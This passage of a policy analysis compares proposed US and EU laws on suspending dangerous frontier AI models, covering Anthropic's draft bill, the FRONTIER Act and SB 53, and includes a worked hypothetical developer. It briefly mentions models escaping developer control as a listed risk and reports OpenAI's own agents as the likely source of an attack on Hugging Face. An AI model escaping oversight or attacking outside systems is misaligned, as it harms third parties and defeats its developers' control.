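Outside evaluators registered with the department would periodically assess each developer and its models. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that companies could pay the evaluators directly, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator that hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient. In June, Anthropic had suggested that agencies could assign the best evaluators at random, which would address this problem better.

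The reported terms also leave open what evaluators may publish. This matters because a developer can have control over publication, as OpenAI did when it had to approve METR's post about its work on GPT-5.6 Sol. The draft would make developers disclose their own findings, but an evaluator who disagreed with the company's summary would need a separate right to say so in public.

Outside audits have the widest support of any part of these plans. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that both large developers and safety advocates already backed disclosure and third-party auditing, according to Saxena. The federal blueprint that OpenAI published in June also includes audits, but it would not let auditors or the government block a release. In a critique of the blueprint, Khan argues that the audits depend on methods that do not yet exist.

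### How a suspension would work under the draft

Anthropic's draft bill would require an evaluator that finds an "imminent enumerated risk" to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. To suspend the model, the department would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington. The draft would bar every other federal agency and official from halting a model's development, deployment or internal use, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

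The government would have to identify a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. SB 53 also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under the reported wording, the government could not suspend a model for being able to guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, which is a chemical weapon.

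Charlie Bullock, of the think tank Institute for Law & AI, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. The bill's July text supports him on at least two points. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a model without going to court first. It would also require a licence for the outside bodies that assess the largest developers, whereas evaluators under Anthropic's proposal would register.

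Anthropic's draft would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, the same three areas as the FRONTIER Act's July text. In June, Anthropic wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". The draft is consistent with that position only if it is strong enough to count as such a law.

Bullock had already weighed that trade-off in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), which discusses the FRONTIER Act's predecessor, the Great American AI Act. He called that bill the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping preemption of state law would make it do more harm than good. By that reasoning, a weaker federal law would have to displace even less state law to be worth passing.

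### Should an agency or a judge decide?

The proposals differ most in when a court becomes involved. The table shows who could stop a model under each one.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who could stop a model | Role of the courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Under negotiation; stalled in September | The government | The company could challenge a block |
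| AI Safety Board bill | Blocked in the Senate on 29 September | No stop power reported; the board would set enforceable standards | Unclear |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill | The Homeland Security Department | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | House bill; a lead sponsor is rewriting it | The commerce secretary | Review of final orders; only constitutional claims before that |
| White House Accord | Signed and voluntary | Only the company | None |
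| Anthropic's draft | Private draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | A judge decides before any suspension |

Supporters of an agency can first argue that it would act faster. When the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it reportedly gave Anthropic as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The process in Anthropic's draft would take longer. If an evaluator finished its work on a Monday and reported that Thursday, the department took a week to prepare its case, and the judge took another week to decide, the ruling would come 17 days after the assessment. If the company published the model's weights during that time, the ruling would come too late to recall them.

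A judge can act faster than that in an emergency, because federal courts can issue temporary orders before hearing the full case. A statute could also give the government early access, so that it found most dangers in time for a hearing. With 45 days' access, for example, the department could test for a month and still leave a judge two weeks before the planned release.

An agency or judge can't stop a danger before someone notices it. In July, OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face to identify its own agents as the likely source, so a faster decision-maker would have made no difference. A quick decision matters more when a company has detected a danger and refuses to act, or when it is about to publish a model's weights.

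The choice also affects how much the government has to prove. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, the secretary makes the finding and a court would usually defer to it, while under Anthropic's draft the department would have to persuade a judge first. Because tests can't give a reliable probability that someone will use a model to kill 50 people, the government might lose a close case under Anthropic's draft that it could have won under the FRONTIER Act.

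Having technical staff does not guarantee that an agency would handle such evidence better than a judge. In the Fable episode, CAISI had tested the models, but its evaluations reportedly had little influence on the decision. A hearing before a judge would at least force officials to produce their tests and let the company's experts challenge them. But someone would still have to explain the tests to a judge with no background in machine learning, and the company could usually afford more experts than the government.

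The strongest argument for involving a judge is that officials could misuse the power. In March, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and three months later another department forced the company's best models offline. The Atlantic Council notes that the government disclosed no specific threat and lifted the controls through a privately negotiated agreement, which left other developers without guidance. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* objects to a few people making decisions in private in response to non-public reports.

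One official told Politico anonymously that the government used export controls only as "a last resort", after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. If that is accurate, the government believed it faced an urgent danger and had no better tool. A statute with a court procedure would have given officials a proper way to act and Anthropic a way to answer them. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to write a public process into law, because the next administration could undo anything a president sets up alone.

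Requiring court approval protects companies from government overreach but doesn't make the government act when a model is dangerous. Under Anthropic's draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to suspend a model. If the department ignored an evaluator's report of an imminent risk, no other agency could step in, because the draft would bar them from acting. The FRONTIER Act also depends on the commerce secretary's willingness to act. Inaction may be more likely than overreach under a president who has promised never to "stifle" AI. A statute could require the department to publish its reasons when it declines to act on such a report, with the dangerous details removed.

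Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft also require the danger to be imminent. This may work well enough for cyberattacks, since an agent that has started breaking into a power grid is plainly an imminent threat. It may work less well for biological weapons. For example, tests might show that a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, but that the novice would need a year in the laboratory. Any deaths would then be at least a year away on the day of release. But if the company publishes the weights that day, no one can keep the model from the novice afterward.

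The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem, because its definition of "imminent" can be read to include a serious risk that exists now. But a judge who read the reported wording of Anthropic's draft narrowly would refuse to act until the virus was nearly finished. Lawmakers could fix this with a test of whether waiting would remove the last good opportunity to prevent the harm. Companies would reasonably worry that such a test could justify stopping almost any powerful model, so it would also need to require a strong finding of danger.

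Most of the failures in 2026 fell well below either threshold. Business Today points out that none of the disclosed incidents killed people on a large scale or caused billions of dollars in damage. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra instead of shelving it, a court or a secretary would probably have lacked grounds to intervene. Smaller powers, such as an order to fix a weakness before launch, would suit these cases better.

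The best arguments on each side support combining agency orders with court review. An agency could impose a stop of a few days on its own authority, and the stop would lapse unless a judge extended it. A mistaken order would then delay a company by a few days, rather than the 19 days that Fable 5 was offline, and the agency could respond to a real emergency without waiting for a hearing. The FRONTIER Act's July text lets the agency act on its own authority, but its provisional orders can last 45 days with almost no court review.

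### Prospects after the midterms

The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027, according to Lau and colleagues. More than half the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so a united Democratic majority would still need four Republican votes. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican votes in the Senate and about 31 in the House.

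The parties have some common ground. In November Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of a SAFE AI Act. The outline has no legal force and differs from the SAFE AI Act that Warner proposed in July, which would have NIST lead a process for testing and verifying models. Beyer also co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety with Moran, the Republican sponsor of the kill switch bill, and George Whitesides, a Democrat. The caucus has more than two dozen members and plans to help write bills and to assess the causes of AI incidents for Congress.

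Cruz told AP, in a report carried by the broadcaster WFTV, that he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. He opposes a proposal by Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, for a select committee on AI, which would take the subject away from existing committees such as his. Some incoming Democratic chairs in the House are lobbying against a similar panel there. Arguments over which committee is in charge could slow a bill.

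Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will enter the House in January. Crowell & Moring reports that he wants independently verified safety standards and fines for companies that violate them. This would be a federal version of the kind of duty Newsom vetoed in 2024. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further, banning superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development until a federal safety agency exists.

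As of 4 December, AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law. The leading proposals were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, compulsory incident reports and transparency rules. Some lawmakers also wanted a kill switch. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes audits, told AP she saw "real dealmaking potential" because the public was paying attention and states were passing their own laws. In a September poll by AP and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

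The main obstacle is still getting Trump's signature. Owen Daniels of CSET suggested that Democrats align their proposals with the legislative framework in which the White House asked Congress in March to protect children, keep electricity prices down, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI. None of those aims requires testing frontier models. Preemption of state laws is a more obvious concession to offer Trump, since he has wanted a single federal standard for at least a year. Trahan's planned revision of the FRONTIER Act would displace only weaker state laws, so it would offer him less preemption than the July bill did.

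## One model taken through each law and bill

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state and international laws on frontier AI share four elements: a written safety framework, public disclosure, an assessment of dangerous capabilities, and measures to reduce the risk. Laws with these elements can still treat the same model very differently, as a worked example shows.

Company C is hypothetical. Over the past 36 months, it has had $8 billion in revenue and spent $12 billion on AI. It has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations. On day 0, the company's own tests suggest the model gives material help with making a biological weapon. The company plans to release the model on day 60.

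This example assumes that C had more than $500 million in revenue last year, sells in Europe, has signed the EU's Code of Practice and passed every threshold long ago. It also assumes that each law or bill applies on its own and that its start-up period is over. In reality, only SB 53 and the EU's AI Act had legal force in early December 2026. The 45-day access bill is Senator Warner's proposal for an AI Safety Board. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* calls the bill the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. In the table, "not reported" means that published accounts of Warner's bill or of Anthropic's private draft do not settle the point.

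| Law or proposal | When outsiders learn of the result | Who must test | Standard for release | Who may stop it | On what proof | Cost of ignoring the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (law) | Day 60, in a public summary | Nobody, unless C's framework promises a test | C's own framework | No official | Not applicable; a penalty requires proof of a violation | Up to $1 million per violation |
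| EU AI Act (law) and Code (voluntary) | Outside evaluators before release; the AI Office on day 60, with the full report by day 81 | C and, under the Code, independent evaluators | C's own measurable criteria, which the AI Office can question | The Commission | No case has settled this | Up to 3% of annual turnover, or about $80 million |
| S. 2938 (bill) | No fixed day | The Energy Department | Taking part; no pass mark | No official, if C takes part | Failure to take part or hand over materials | At least $1 million a day |
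| 45-day access bill (blocked in the Senate) | The board gets the model by day 15; a duty to share results is not reported | Not reported | Standards the board would write | No stop power reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (bill) | Day 60, in a public report; the IVO can ask earlier | C, as its framework and federal rules require | C's framework, subject to federal minimum requirements | The commerce secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million a day for defying an order |
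| Anthropic's draft (private) | Within 72 hours of an evaluator finding an imminent risk; otherwise not reported | C and, periodically, a registered evaluator | Not reported | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | A foreseeable and imminent risk of mass harm from a listed cause | Not reported |

### What officials would know before release

Only the 45-day bill sets a deadline before release for giving officials access to the model. The board could run its own tests from day 15 and would have about six weeks to find out what C already knew on day 0. Requiring developers to submit their own test results with the model would save the board much of that time.

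S. 2938, the U.S. Senate bill, has a similar weakness. Its list of materials that the Energy Department may request doesn't include the developer's own test results. The list isn't exhaustive, so the department could ask for them, but C would not have to provide them unless asked.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO could ask for C's results on day 1, and C would have to give it timely access. An IVO that was watching closely might learn of the danger almost two months before the public. But the bill doesn't require C to alert the IVO to an alarming result, and an IVO that had just finished a six-monthly report might not ask for new results until after the release.

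In Europe, the evaluators would probably be the first outsiders to know. If they took the Code's minimum of 20 business days, they would have to start by about day 32. The AI Office might not know until day 60, and if C used the Code's extension, it might not get the full report until day 81.

The public reports due on day 60 might contain little about the weapon. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both allow redactions to protect public safety, and C would have good reason to remove any description of how the model helps. Under SB 53, C would keep the unredacted text in its own files, so a California official might learn only that C had removed something and why. Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, C would have to send the under secretary an unredacted copy, so a federal official could read the finding on release day.

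### Whether the finding could stop the release

C's result might not count as a catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act covers help with a biological weapon only if that help is not publicly available. It also excludes information available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) has a similar exception for public information.

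C's testers would therefore need to compare people using the model with people using textbooks and a search engine. If the only comparison group had no help, C could argue that the result proved nothing the law covers. The exception is sensible, because a law shouldn't treat a model as dangerous for repeating what is in a library. But a model might give a novice real help without revealing any secret, by finding scattered public facts, putting them in order and correcting the novice's mistakes. The wording doesn't make clear whether that help is "publicly available".

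S. 2938's list of incidents covers use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, a foreign terrorist organisation or "another adversary of the United States Government". A lone amateur with no political aim might not fit any of these categories. The department would probably test for the same skill anyway and could recommend ways to contain the risk, but C would not have to follow its recommendations.

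If the finding does count, the EU rules give C the strongest duty to withhold the model, because a signatory to the Code may not release a model whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable. Under SB 53, the same finding would require C to withhold the model only if C had promised to do so in its framework.

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft differ most if C decides to go ahead. If an outside assessor concludes on day 45 that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, both proposals would require that the Commerce Department be notified by day 48.

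Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could serve a provisional order that day if the danger was too urgent for advance notice. The order could last until day 93, so C could not legally release the model on day 60.

Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have 12 days to persuade a judge. If the department took a week to prepare its case and the judge took a week to decide it, the ruling would come on day 62, two days after the release. The judge could issue a temporary order to hold the release until then, if the draft allows one.

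If the secretary served a provisional order on day 10, the earliest possible date, it would lapse by day 55, before the planned release, and the secretary could not issue another on the same facts. The secretary can make a final order only while a provisional one is in effect, so the findings and any hearing would have to be completed within those 45 days.

The secretary's order could allow the release subject to specified safeguards instead of banning it completely. For example, it could let C offer the model through its own servers with biological filters but not publish the weights. This would often be better than a ban for a model that is useful to most customers and dangerous in the hands of a few.

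### What it would cost C to go ahead

C's revenue averages about $7.3 million a day, so SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million equals roughly three hours' revenue. If C broke several promises in its framework, the attorney general could seek a penalty for each, but the total would probably still be small for a company of this size. A European fine of $80 million equals about 11 days' revenue.

The same broken promise would cost C more under the FRONTIER Act, which sets a penalty of up to $1 million for each day the violation continues. C could still pay the maximum every day and keep most of its revenue. Defying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, which is more than C takes in, and executives who wilfully defied one could go to prison. S. 2938 sets a minimum fine but no maximum, so its deterrent effect would depend on how far above the minimum the fines went.

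C could also release the model without a fine if it cooperated, unless the secretary issued an order under the FRONTIER Act. Both S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act reserve their largest penalties for companies that refuse to cooperate or disobey.

### If C only uses the model internally

If C instead cancels the release and keeps the model for its own researchers, SB 53 no longer requires it to publish a report on the model. C still has to send California's emergency office a confidential summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. It might leave out the biological result, arguing that the result concerned what customers could do, not what its own staff would do. Whether that argument works may depend on whether C's assessment considered a dishonest employee.

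Warner's bill counts its 45 days back from a release, so the reported terms set no date for access if there is no release. The board's standards might cover internal use, but nobody has written them. S. 2938's ban on deployment would not apply. The bill's duty to take part in the testing programme might, but C could dispute this by arguing that it had not built the model for use in commerce.

The EU's AI Act probably doesn't apply if only C's San Francisco researchers use the model. If C builds the model into a tool for its engineers in Dublin, C may have to meet the same testing duties as it would for a public release.

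The outcome changes least under the FRONTIER Act. The IVO must assess risks from internal use, and the secretary can suspend that use. C must also send the under secretary a summary of these risks every three months, unless the under secretary agrees to a different schedule. If the IVO finished a report on day 100 that discussed the biological finding, C would have to publish a redacted version by day 130, even though it had never released the model.

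For a model that C keeps to itself, theft may be the most serious biological risk. A post on the forum LessWrong, *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm. One of them is unauthorised access to a model's weights. If C discovered on day 20 that someone had copied the weights, it would have to tell the under secretary by day 23. SB 53 would not require a report until it was too late for officials to look for the thief before an attack.

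Published accounts of Anthropic's draft don't confirm whether a judge could suspend internal use, but the draft bars other agencies from doing so, which suggests that a judge could.

### If C is a much smaller company

In this case, the model, the test result and the planned release on day 60 are the same as in the original plan, and only C's size is different. C has now had $300 million in revenue and spent $2 billion on AI over the 36 months.

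The outcome changes most under SB 53. C can't have earned more than $500 million last year, so it no longer needs a framework and doesn't have to publish its assessments. On day 60, it has to publish only basic information such as the model's languages and intended uses. It would not have to disclose the biological result. It could not lawfully make a materially false statement about the risk, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty for a developer of this size that does.

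The FRONTIER Act would put C in its middle tier, because C's revenue exceeds $50 million and its spending exceeds $1 billion. C would need a framework and an annual compliance audit, and its public report on day 60 would have to include the results of assessments under the framework. The federal bill would therefore require a company that spends heavily and earns little to disclose more than the California law it would displace.

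But C would no longer need an IVO. The secretary could still suspend the model, since the emergency power covers every frontier developer, but no licensed assessor would have to refer the danger within 72 hours. Unless someone warned the secretary, the department might not learn of the result until release day.

C's small size doesn't change its basic duties under the EU rules or S. 2938, but it would make the fines much harder to treat as a business expense. Three percent of C's average annual revenue is now only $3 million, so the EU's alternative maximum of €15 million applies. The minimum fine under S. 2938 is more than three times C's average daily revenue.

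Published accounts of Warner's bill give no size threshold, so it is unclear whether the bill would cover C. If Anthropic's draft uses the thresholds in its June framework, which include spending over $1 billion a year on AI research, whether it covers C depends on how much C spent each year. C would be exempt if it spent about $670 million in each of three years, but would be covered in the third year if it spent $200 million, then $600 million, then $1.2 billion.

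Rapid growth would also matter under the FRONTIER Act, which gives a developer 90 days to hire an IVO after it first reaches the top tier. If C grew quickly and crossed the last threshold on day 0, it could release the model on day 60 and still have 30 days left to hire one.
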